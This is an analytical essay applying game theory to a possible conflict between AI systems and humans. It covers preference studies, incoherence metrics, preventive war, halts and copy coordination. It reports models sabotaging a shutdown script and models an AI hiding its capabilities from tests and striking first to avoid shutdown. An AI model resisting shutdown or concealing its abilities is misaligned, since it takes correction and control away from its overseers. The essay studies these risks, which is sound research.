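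The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The preferred outcome did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models could have done better, because when Zhou and Ackerman stressed the importance of performing well, quality improved in 25 of the 28 combinations and the work won 76.8 percent of the time. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" had some effect.

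Promises and threats work by tying the other side's behaviour to something it wants or wants to avoid. The sponsor's offer was a small promise, and it achieved nothing. If an AI system in conflict with humans responded in the same way, concessions and deterrence would both fail, and humans would have to rely on instructions or physical control.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment can support. The outcomes mostly concerned other people, such as lives saved in a particular country, so the models had nothing of their own at stake. The models also may not have treated the sponsor as real. Outcomes did matter in one condition, where Zhou and Ackerman attached a harmful cause to winning. The models' work got worse, and it won only 40.5 percent of the time against work with no cause attached.

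The larger difference is between accepting a deal and carrying it out. Accepting an offer is a choice between two outcomes, and the fitted utilities predict such choices well. Keeping an agreement takes sustained work, such as guarding a facility or reporting violations, and the rankings had no effect on that kind of work. An AI system might therefore accept a deal for the reasons the bargaining model gives, then work no harder to keep it than it would for a deal it disliked.

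Models do seem to act on preferences of some kind in strategic settings, but asking them is a poor way to identify those preferences. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used 15 tests, ten established and five new, to measure the weight three models gave to their own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The same models then played three games in which these aims conflicted. All three gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost none in the games.

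The preferences and decision habits that Abels and colleagues inferred from one game helped to predict the models' choices in the others, so the models' behaviour was not random. But humans who prepared for a negotiation by questioning an AI system would mistake a selfish partner for a generous one and offer too little, much as they would if the system had hidden its strength.

Inferring preferences from behaviour can also go wrong. In one set of experiments, models working through a series of problems often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looked like a preference for survival. Graham and colleagues describe a follow-up in which the resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Humans who had inferred a survival preference from the first result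 might have made concessions to avoid a conflict that clearer instructions would have prevented.

### Rankings that hold across contexts

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether a model's utilities depend on the task it is doing. Five models compared 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and changes to the AI itself. They made these comparisons with no particular task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. Nobody told them to adopt a different personality.

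The models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Saving lives generally stayed above receiving money. But 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed by a factor of 2.47 between contexts.

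In a settlement, each side gives up some things in return for others. Suppose an AI system gives up a freedom that it values at 60 in return for computing power that it values at 100. If its exchange rate between the two shifts by a factor of 2.47 in the next context, the freedom may be worth about 148 to it, and it will want to leave a deal that it was right to accept.

Some of the shifts involved outcomes that would matter in a conflict with humans. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a modification of itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions listed. It did so for two regions in the video-blog context and for none in the other three contexts. Of the five models, it was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model was the least, so these results give little evidence that more capable models have more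 settled preferences.

Trhlik and colleagues do not separate a change in what a model prefers from a change in what it infers the user wants. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what a Reddit user would choose, as a novelist gives a character opinions. This would make the results less informative about the model's own values, if it has any. But the other side of a bargain would still need to know what the system will do in each setting.

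Explicit instructions can have a much larger effect. Abels and colleagues gave their models 24 descriptions of what to care about, ranging from pure self-interest to pure concern for the environment. The preferences they inferred broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between intended and inferred preferences of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. If an AI system gets its aims from its instructions, humans may be bargaining in part with whoever wrote those instructions.

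The same problem affects experiments in which language models play the leaders of states. In the best-known recent example, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put frontier models in simulated nuclear crises. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie 2026) summarises the results. Three models played 21 multi-turn match-ups, and on each turn they had to reflect on the situation, forecast the opponent's move and then act. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear war in 76 percent.

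The simulations show that language models can play a strategic role over several turns, making threats and predicting an opponent's moves, but often fail to settle before doing great damage. They do not show that the models wanted anything for themselves, because each was playing a state in a scenario that a researcher had written. Panda and Reddie suggest that the escalation reflects the training text, since the classic works on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve far more than backing down or accepting defeat. They also argue that the games reveal little about how human leaders would behave. The games reveal just as little about a conflict between AI and humanity, which they did not simulate.

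### The "hot mess" debate

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Only a system that fails in the first way has consistent preferences that a bargain could appeal to.

They separate the two by splitting a model's error into bias and variance. A clock that always runs ten minutes fast has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A clock that is ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half has no bias, because its average is right, but it has a variance of 100. The total error is the same:

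error = bias² + variance.

Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so the first clock scores 0 and the second scores 1. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

Hägele and colleagues ran several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. In larger Qwen3 models, this share was smaller on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance,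 which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. If so, the bargaining model would leave out much of the danger, because an offer can't prevent an accident that nobody decided to cause.

Critics reply that error incoherence is not incoherence in the ordinary sense, because it measures the make-up of a system's errors, not how many there are. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would score 99.9 percent even though it nearly always did what it was aiming to do. A good poker player who bluffs at random would also show a lot of variance. Graham and colleagues scored invented answers with the original code and found that a model that is right eight times out of nine gets the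 maximum incoherence score of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125.

Graham and colleagues also applied four other measures of consistency to the original data, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest by all four measures. This is good evidence that the rise on hard questions comes largely from the formula. As a model improves, it makes fewer of the errors that it repeats every time, so occasional errors make up a larger share of those that remain.

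A summary of the work by Hägele and colleagues makes a more cautious claim about size than the paper does, and describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent. It also gives a reason for using the ratio, which is that it separates the type of error from the rate of error. That distinction is reasonable to measure, but the ratio can't show whether a system is coherent enough to bargain with.

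The finding about longer reasoning has a different weakness. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. Hägele and colleagues controlled for this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent. A critic answers that some questions may simply have more answers that look defensible after long thought, whether a person or a model is thinking. This objection weakens the claim that long reasoning causes erratic errors, but the correlation is still enough to forecast that failures on long, hard tasks will often be erratic.

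Neither finding reveals much about a system that pursues a goal of its own. Researchers can calculate error incoherence only where they already know the right answer, so the measure cannot detect an aim that nobody specified. Hägele and colleagues also worry that if developers train a system towards a badly chosen objective, consistent errors will dominate as it becomes more capable. Such a system would be dangerous, but its aims might be stable enough for a bargain to work.

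### Bargaining with a noisy chooser

Bargaining theory can accommodate parties that sometimes choose wrongly. In 1995 the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses better options more often than worse ones and takes the other's mistakes into account. The political scientist Curtis Signorino later used the idea in statistical models of international conflict.

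In the usual version, an AI system that expects 0.4 from war accepts an offer of x with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − 0.4))).

The number k measures how precisely the system chooses. If k is 0, the system is equally likely to accept or reject any offer, and as k grows, its choices get closer to those of a perfectly rational actor. The system has a 73 percent chance of accepting an offer of 0.5 if k is 10 and a 99 percent chance if k is 50.

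| Offer to the AI | Chance of acceptance, k = 10 | Chance of acceptance, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 88% | over 99.9% |

Humans also expect 0.4 from war in this example, so they would never offer more than 0.6. If k is 10, even that offer leaves a 12 percent chance of refusal. Humans who care only about their own expected share would do best to offer 0.4. The AI would accept half the time, leaving them 0.6, and war would give them 0.4 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Offering 0.5 would make war less likely but would give them only about 0.47 on average. If k is 50, their best offer is about 0.44, and the chance of war falls to 12 percent.

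In this example, neither side has private information, and neither doubts that the other will keep the deal. Fearon's rational parties would always settle under these conditions. Noise is therefore a separate cause of war. It can affect what the humans do as well as what the AI does, because the humans respond to an unreliable partner by risking an offer that concedes less.

Noise can also prevent a war. If humans will offer only 0.3, a perfectly rational AI would fight, while one with a k of 10 would accept 27 percent of the time. Noise matters less when war is more destructive. If war would destroy 0.6 of the prize, each side would expect only 0.2 from fighting, and an AI with a k of 10 would accept an even split 95 percent of the time.

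A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, turning internal scores for the possible tokens into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster show that this step has exactly the same mathematical form as the economists' formula for noisy choice. A setting called temperature controls the noise, and halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling k. An operator could therefore make a single-token choice more predictable by lowering the temperature, but a system that reasons at length before it decides has many more chances to go wrong.

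Some mistakes may not depend on the stakes. Abels and colleagues allow for lapses, in which a model picks an option at random regardless of what the options are worth. With two options and a lapse rate of 2 percent, the system would refuse 1 percent of the time however good the offer was. If it had to renew the agreement every month and any refusal meant war, the chance of avoiding war for a year would be about 89 percent (0.99¹²).

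Combining several attempts can reduce the noise. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers from several attempts cut the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. If 11 instances each have a 73 percent chance of accepting an offer, and the majority decides, the chance of acceptance rises to 95 percent. This assumes that the instances make mistakes independently, which may not be true of copies of the same model.

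Quantal response describes random mistakes around a fixed ranking, so it does not cover the shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found, which varied systematically with context. If a system would settle for 0.4 in one context and hold out for 0.6 in another, humans face much the same problem as when they don't know how strong an opponent is. This problem may be harder to solve, because an opponent that knows its own strength can at least try to reveal it, while a system may not be able to predict its own preferences in a new context.

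### Must capable systems become coherent?

Some researchers expect these irregularities to disappear as AI improves. Their main argument is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money through trades it willingly accepts. For example, an agent might prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and be willing to pay 1 for each trade up. If it starts with Z, it will pay to swap Z for Y, then Y for X, then X for Z, which leaves it with Z again and 3 poorer. Economists call this a money pump. The researchers argue that a capable agent would notice such losses and correct the preferences that cause them, or else competition and further training would remove agents that did not. The remaining agents would behave as if they maximised expected utility, which means scoring all outcomes on a single scale and always choosing the option with the highest average score.

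Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) disputes the claim that an agent whose preferences violate certain conditions must end up with something worse than it could have had. The theorems usually cited for this claim show only that if an agent's preferences satisfy the conditions, its choices can be described as maximising expected utility.

Thornley's main example is an agent with gaps in its preferences. Such an agent may have no preference between A and B, and still have none if A gets slightly worse. It might therefore swap A for B, and then swap B for the worse version of A. It can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that it considers worse than one it has already turned down. This rule lets it keep the gaps in its preferences without being exploited. Adam Bales similarly argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that even if advanced AI avoids exploitation,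 it won't necessarily act as if it maximises expected utility.

Thornley and Bales show that capability does not logically entail coherence, but coherence might still follow in practice. Critics of the "hot mess" paper point out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can carry out long, difficult projects, and that a system that kept changing its aim would never finish one. This practical argument is more convincing than the logical one, but it supports a narrower conclusion, because a system can keep one aim throughout a project without having a fixed view of how much computing power it would accept in exchange for an off-switch. Utilities fitted to forced choices became more coherent as models grew, but Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend on their ladders.

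A bargain can still work when an AI system's preferences have some gaps. Suppose the system clearly prefers war to any share below 0.35 and peace to war at any share above 0.45, but has no settled preference in between. Humans can't predict how it will respond to an offer of 0.4, and raising the offer to 0.42 may not help. An offer between 0.45 and 0.6 would still be better for both sides than war. Humans have to offer more to secure peace because of the gap, but it prevents a bargain only if it covers the whole bargaining range.

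## Does a preventive attack on AI depend on the AI having long-term goals?

In a preventive war, the attacker is the party that has to look ahead. Here the attacker is humanity, which has to forecast how much it will be able to keep once AI is stronger. The bargaining model's account of preventive war may therefore still apply to an AI system that doesn't plan beyond its current task, or whose aims shift from one context to the next, even though such a system seems a poor fit for the role of a rising power.

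### A choice over two periods

Powell models preventive war as a bargain that the parties renew every period, forever. Two periods are enough to show how it works. The numbers in the example below are invented for illustration.

Humans and an AI divide a prize worth 1 in each period. If they go to war now, humans win with chance h<sub>1</sub>. If they fight in the later period, humans win with chance h<sub>2</sub>, which is lower because the AI has grown stronger. A war costs humans c, and a war now settles both periods, because the winner keeps the prize for good. Humans' discount factor is D, so war now is worth

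h<sub>1</sub>(1 + D) − c.

If humans keep the peace, they get x now, the most that the AI will concede. In the later period, the stronger AI has to offer them only what they could get by fighting at that point, which is h<sub>2</sub> − c. Peace is therefore worth

x + D(h<sub>2</sub> − c).

Suppose h<sub>1</sub> is 0.8, h<sub>2</sub> is 0.1, c is 0.1, and D is 1, so that humans care equally about both periods. War now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to humans. Fighting later would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the AI can keep the whole second prize, and peace is worth only x to humans. The AI can't raise x above 1, the whole of the first prize. Humans therefore attack, because war gives them 1.5 and peace gives them at most 1.

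War leaves both sides worse off. If it also reduces the AI's payoff by 0.1, the AI expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting. A peace that gave humans 0.8 in each period would be worth 1.6 to them and 0.4 to the AI. The AI will have plenty to share in the later period, but nothing will force it to share then.

Peace would still fail if humans made the later offer. They could hold out for 0.2, since the AI would expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting, but peace would then be worth at most 1.2 to them, which is still less than 1.5. Baliga and Sjöström prove more generally that if the parties are patient enough and one side's chance of winning is about to rise, no series of short-term deals can keep the peace permanently, whatever the bargaining procedure.

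How large does the shift have to be? In Powell's version, very patient parties fight if

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the fall in the declining side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 0.2, a fall of more than 0.25 is enough. Powell gets this result by assuming that the declining side receives the entire prize in the first round, so a more generous offer by the rising side could not have prevented the war.

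### Whose patience matters

Powell gives both sides the same discount factor, so his model cannot show which side's patience leads to war. In the two-period example, D is the humans' discount factor. The AI's discount factor, D<sub>AI</sub>, affects the comparison only through x.

The AI will concede a share now if it does at least as well as it would by fighting now. If a is its own cost of war, the most it will concede is

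x = h<sub>1</sub> + a + D<sub>AI</sub>(h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub> + c),

up to a limit of 1. An AI that ignores the future has a D<sub>AI</sub> of 0. It would expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting over the current prize, so it insists on keeping 0.1 and concedes 0.9. An AI that cares about the later period will give up the whole of the first prize, because it expects to hold everything afterwards. It doesn't have to be very patient to do this. With these numbers, a D<sub>AI</sub> of 0.125 is enough.

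Peace is therefore worth 1.0 to humans if the AI is patient and 0.9 if it is not. Peace is harder to achieve when the rising party is short-sighted, because a party that doesn't value its own future won't give up anything now to reach it.

Humans attack in both of these cases, but in a closer case the AI's patience can determine whether they attack. Suppose that humans' chance of winning falls only to 0.65, so that they could expect 0.55 in the later period. A patient AI would concede all of the first prize, which makes peace worth 1.55 to humans, slightly more than war. An AI that ignored the future would concede only 0.9, which makes peace worth 1.45, less than war, so humans would attack.

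Even a short-sighted AI will use its new strength in the second period to get more of the prize, as long as it wants more of whatever is available at the time. That desire for more of the current prize is the only goal the AI must have for a preventive motive to exist.

A lack of long-term goals can remove the motive for preventive war only if the humans are the ones who lack them. If the AI concedes 0.9, attacking is worthwhile for the humans only if D is above 0.25, and if it concedes everything, D has to be above 0.375. A government that cared about little beyond the next election might therefore let a dangerous shift in power go ahead.

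A model by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro, described by Baliga and Sjöström, seems to support the opposite conclusion. In it, the rising side chooses whether to invest in a new military technology, and its rival might offer it a generous share in return for holding back. A more patient rising side gains more from a permanent shift in power, but the investment costs the same. A very patient side may therefore be impossible to buy off.

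The power shift in the two-period example comes from outside the AI, which is closer to the present situation than a shift the AI has to bring about itself. Companies decide whether to build data centres and train more capable models, so AI can grow stronger without any AI system planning for it. If AI systems had to build up their own strength, short-sightedness would make them safer, since an AI that ignored the later period would have no reason to invest in it. Debs and Monteiro's result will matter more if AI systems take over decisions about data centres and training.

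### A strong AI that may not use its strength

The example assumes that a stronger AI will certainly press its advantage. Given how unevenly current models' stated preferences affect their behaviour, that is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the AI uses its strength with chance r, and otherwise leaves humans the 0.8 that their earlier strength would have earned them. If the AI concedes 0.9 in the first period, peace is worth

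0.9 + (1 − r) × 0.8 = 1.7 − 0.8r.

War is still worth 1.5, so humans do better by attacking only if r is above 0.25. If r is 0.1, they get 1.62 from peace and should wait. If r is 0.5, they get 1.3 from peace and should attack.

Incoherence in the AI thus does not by itself remove the motive for a preventive attack. Evidence that AI systems often fail to pursue their interests gives humans a reason to lower r, but the argument for attacking fails only if r falls below a threshold that depends heavily on the cost of the war.

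| Cost of war to humans | Attack pays if r is above (AI concedes 0.9) | Attack pays if r is above (AI concedes 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87.5% |

The cost of 0.1 is probably too low for a war against systems that run much of the economy. At a cost of 0.5, an attack would make sense only if humans were fairly sure that a stronger AI would turn on them. Arguing about the cost of war may therefore do more to prevent one than arguing about whether AI systems are coherent.

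A low r offers only limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, r has to cover the whole period of AI dominance. A 3 percent chance each year that a strong AI permanently takes everything adds up to about 26 percent over ten years, although a late loss does less harm than an early one. Second, the result depends on the assumption that an AI that does not use its strength leaves humans with 0.8. If its mistakes left them with only 0.5, peace would be worth at most 1.4, and humans would do better to attack even if r were zero.

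In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a similar problem between states. They ask how the United States could keep rivals from attacking it out of fear that it will use powerful AI to destroy them as independent countries. A rival may doubt that AI can give any state such an advantage, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it in this way. Patell and Guest argue that because of these doubts, modest reassurance might keep a rival below the threshold for war. If a rival gave each of these three claims a 60 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance that all three are true would be 0.6³, or about 22 percent, just below the 25 percent in the example.

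Two obstacles to reassurance seem worse for AI systems than for states. The first is that a state's conduct while others can still punish it reveals little about what it would do once they can't. The same is true of an AI system that behaves well while humans can shut it down. The second is that intentions can change. The standard theory of costly signals assumes that a party's type, meaning its hidden motives, stays fixed, but governments change and so do the people in them. This problem is unusually severe for an AI system whose preferences vary with context. Its inconsistency may make it less likely to use its strength, but also makes it harder for the system to convince anyone that it won't.

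Better information about r does not always make peace more likely either. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions to find out. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they grew more confident that no concession they could accept would satisfy him, and Britain moved closer to war. Goldstein's proposal to measure AI capabilities better could likewise move humans closer to war if the results persuaded them that they were about to decline.

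### When the AI strikes first

The critics' argument is stronger when the AI is the attacker. A rising party usually does better by waiting, since it will be stronger later. It has reason to strike early only if it expects to lose its chance, for example because humans are preparing to shut it down. Baliga and Sjöström call an attack that forestalls an imminent one preemptive rather than preventive.

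Suppose that the AI holds 0.2 of the prize in the first period and expects humans to shut it down before the second. If it does nothing, it gets 0.2. If it attacks, it gets

0.2(1 + D<sub>AI</sub>) − 0.1.

This is 0.1 for an AI that ignores the future, so that AI should do nothing. It is 0.3 for an AI that values both periods equally, so that AI should attack. The two options are equally good when D<sub>AI</sub> is 0.5. The AI's long-term goals are essential here because all it gains by fighting is a future in which it still exists.

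The AI need not look very far ahead. An AI system may resist a shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its current task, which is one interpretation of the experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script. An AI that cares only about finishing its task might start a war over what happens next year if the task takes a year, but it has no reason to if the task takes an hour.

If AI systems are short-sighted, humans have less reason to fear a surprise attack. But short-sightedness also makes a preventive attack by humans safer, because the AI is less likely to see it coming and strike first. Humans who believe that AI lacks long-term goals could therefore expect a lower cost from attacking it, and in the table above a lower cost means that a smaller r is enough to justify war.

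### Halting instead of fighting

Humans may be able to stop the power shift without a war. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. After the first, humans can halt the transition to more capable and independent AI, which preserves the existing agreement and its payoffs. If they let the transition continue, the two sides make a new agreement, and by then the AI may need humans less, have more bargaining power, or be able to do them more harm if cooperation breaks down.

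Humans halt when the later agreement would leave them worse off than the current one, regardless of how patient the AI is. Mohseni proves that if they would halt at some level of AI independence, bargaining power and ability to harm them, they would also halt at any higher level, as long as the two sides would still reach an agreement there.

In the two-period example, humans would do better with a halt than with an attack. If they could hold the balance of power where it is and keep 0.8 in each period, they would get 1.6, compared with 1.5 from war. A preventive attack makes sense only if a halt is impossible or humans expect it to fail.

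A halt can still be wasteful, because more capable AI might produce much more for both sides to share. Suppose more capable AI would make the second prize worth 3 instead of 1. Humans with a 0.1 chance of winning a war would then expect 3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, so the AI would have to leave them only 0.2. They do better by halting, which gives them 0.8 and the AI 0.2. But if the AI could commit in advance to giving them 1, it would keep 2, and both sides would do better than under a halt.

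Mohseni shows that if the AI can commit in the first period to giving humans a share in the second, no wasteful halts remain. Humans then halt only if no later division would be at least as good as a halt for both sides and better for one. Making the commitment binding is difficult because whoever enforces it may face an AI that can outthink them, and its terms must themselves be bargained over. Mohseni therefore recommends setting up a commitment mechanism while humans can still call a halt.

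An AI that ignores the future would lose nothing now by accepting a commitment that binds it later, so short-sightedness isn't an obstacle to such commitments. But it does undermine arrangements that rely on the AI valuing future trade, such as the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose.

An AI may not need to make a promise if it cares a great deal about humans. Mohseni puts alignment on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the AI values only what humans get. In one worked example, the AI's capability rises fiftyfold between the periods. Wasteful halts occur in 65 percent of the later conditions Mohseni tested when alignment is 0 and in 86 percent when it is 0.8. They disappear only when alignment is above about 0.995. Moderate alignment makes halting more common because it gives humans a better deal in the first period, so they have more to lose by going on. The percentages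 depend on the conditions Mohseni chose to test and are not estimates of how likely a halt is.

Humans also have to know when to halt, and here the AI's long-term goals matter. If humans would stop any AI they knew was highly capable, a capable AI that wants to continue has a reason to look weaker than it is. Mohseni shows that, provided highly capable systems are not too common, both aligned and misaligned ones will hide their abilities if they lose little enough by doing so. For example, if continuing is worth 1 to the AI and tests catch half of all attempts to hide, the AI will hide as long as doing so loses it less than 0.5. An AI that placed no value on continuing would have no reason to hide. Short-sightedness makes it harder to appease humans with concessions, but it would make their tests more reliable.

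Even a successful halt has to be maintained, which may be expensive. Powell describes a separate route to war that doesn't require a change in the balance of power. A state can deter its rival by spending heavily on defence in every period, or it can fight once and, if it wins, stop spending. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into either war or dictatorship. Suppose humans keep 0.8 in each period but have to spend 0.06 of it on guarding against AI. Over two periods, peace is then worth 2 × (0.8 − 0.06) = 1.48, slightly less than the 1.5 from war.

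This argument doesn't require the AI to have long-term goals either. Humans would have to guard against any system that might do serious damage if left alone, and an erratic system might need closer watching than a predictable one.

### Can humanity act as one declining party?

The argument so far assumes little about the AI but a lot about humans, who must have a single payoff and a shared forecast and be able to attack or halt as one. If these assumptions are wrong, the calculation may not predict what any actual group of humans will do.

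Powell's model of a state with two factions shows how division within a state can make an attack more likely. Suppose a state has a 0.8 chance of winning a war that would destroy 0.2 of the prize. It expects 0.64 from fighting, and its opponent would concede up to 0.84 to avoid war, so a united state would settle. But suppose the ruling faction takes 80 percent of whatever the state has while in office and 20 percent once it is out. It has a 50 percent chance of staying in office if the state settles and a 90 percent chance if the state fights and wins, so its expected share is 0.5 after a settlement and 0.74 after a victory. The best settlement is therefore worth 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42 to the faction, while war is worth 0.64 × 0.74, or about 0.47, so the faction goes to war. A government that expected advanced AI to cost it power at home could be in the same position, even if its country would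 do better by settling.

Division can also prevent action that a united humanity would take. Mohseni shows that humans gain from the AI's dependence on them only if someone controls a chokepoint, an input that the AI cannot get elsewhere. Suppose three identical groups can each supply chips, and each would get 0.2 without a deal. If one asks for 0.3, another can offer the same chips for 0.25, and the bidding continues until the winner gets only 0.2. This happens however badly the AI needs chips. The suppliers could avoid it by forming a coalition that controls the supply.

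In a second calculation, Mohseni gives control of such an input to 5 percent of the population. Even if the AI does not care about humans at all, this elite stays better off than it was before AI until the AI can produce 92 percent as much without human help as with it. When the AI can produce half as much without help, everyone else already needs it to have an alignment of 0.81. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If their figures for both matched the elite's, they would not need the AI to be aligned at all at the halfway level.

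If those assumptions are roughly right, the people able to stop AI development would be the last to want to, while those already losing would have a reason to stop it but no power to do so. The two-period example hides this difference because it averages the two groups into a single human payoff.

The disputes of late 2026 over slowing AI development suggest how hard it is for humans to act together. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in an essay that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. Sam Altman, head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, agreed within a day, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the plan. Amodei followed in November with principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is also critical, lists several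 of them, including mandatory testing, a government power to block the training of dangerous models, and a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors.

None of this is an attack on AI, and Amodei's stated aim is to give safety work time to keep up. In the model, that means lowering r before humans' chance of winning falls. But like a halt, it requires companies and governments with different interests to hold back together.

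David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they could simply slow down. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that insisting on their preferred rules first would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to control the regulation meant to restrain them. Axios reported that he made the same charge against the November plan.

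Sacks is right that a company can slow its own work. In a November announcement quoted by Hot Air, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that pauses alone does not stop the shift in power if others can take its place, just as a single chip supplier gains nothing by holding out. The Townhall columnist estimates that Meta's open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If Meta kept up its pace, it could overtake the two leaders during a pause longer than that. Sacks also said that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement, which weakens his case that two companies can control the pace of frontier AI by themselves.

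Amodei's answer, in a passage of his September essay quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, was regulation, because it would also cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Mohseni's result calls for a coalition that jointly controls an input, but when competing companies form one, it looks like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged this in the same essay, writing that it would help for the government to mediate the talks "for antitrust reasons". The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

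The critics' suspicion of Amodei's motives can obstruct a deal even if it is wrong. Rules that slow everyone down could protect the companies already ahead, and those companies cannot easily prove that they would not use the rules that way. Smaller rivals therefore face their own commitment problem, and may resist a slowdown that would make them safer, because they expect it to weaken them against Anthropic and OpenAI.

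The preventive argument shows why an attack or a halt might be worthwhile for humanity as a whole, but it is a poor guide to whether one will happen. It fits a single state better, since a government can order an attack without anyone else's consent. The most likely target might then be another country's AI programme. Patell and Guest consider preventive action of this kind against the United States, though they stress that AI may never give any country the decisive advantage its rivals fear. Such a war would not depend on the AI having long-term goals, or any goals at all, because its owners would supply them.

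## Do copies of one model act as a single party?

Humans are many decision-makers, but the AI side might come closer to being one, because thousands of instances can run on the same weights. Salib and Goldstein's case for modelling copies as one player depends on the copies having identical goals and being able to coordinate, and neither condition is obviously met.

Two copies given the same choice in the same words will tend to decide alike. If one would refuse an order, the other probably would too, even if they have never communicated.

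Copies of one model seldom have the same context. Suppose the buyer and the seller of a house both use the same model to negotiate. One instance tries to lower the price while the other tries to raise it. They may use identical tactics, but any money one gains for its client comes from the other client.

### Cooperation between similar players

In Salib and Goldstein's version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting means attacking. The usual argument for defecting assumes that the other player's choice stays fixed while a player considers changing its own. That assumption is odd for exact copies, because a copy that decides to defect should expect the other to do the same.

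Philosophers disagree about whether this expectation is a reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory treats a player's own choice as evidence of what a similar player will choose, so it favours cooperating with a copy. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so the theory favours defecting.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines a "similarity equilibrium" that covers everything from independent players to exact copies. Each player believes that if it changes strategy, each other player will make the same change with probability b. When all players use the same strategy, they are in a similarity equilibrium if none of them would expect to gain by switching, given that belief.

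If b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If b is 1, the players always move together, so they choose whichever common strategy gives each of them the highest payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Kundu and colleagues mostly use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player that switches from mutual cooperation to defection can expect

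b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b.

If b is at least 0.5, this is no better than the 2 the player already had. A player that switches from mutual defection to cooperation can expect 2b, which is more than the 1 it got from mutual defection only if b is above 0.5. Players should therefore defect when b is below 0.5 and cooperate when it is above.

A stronger temptation to defect makes cooperation harder. Suppose the payoffs are 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Switching outright from mutual cooperation to defection now gives 5 − 4b, which is no better than the original 3 if b is at least 1/2. Switching outright from mutual defection to cooperation gives 3b, which is no better than the original 1 if b is at most 1/3.

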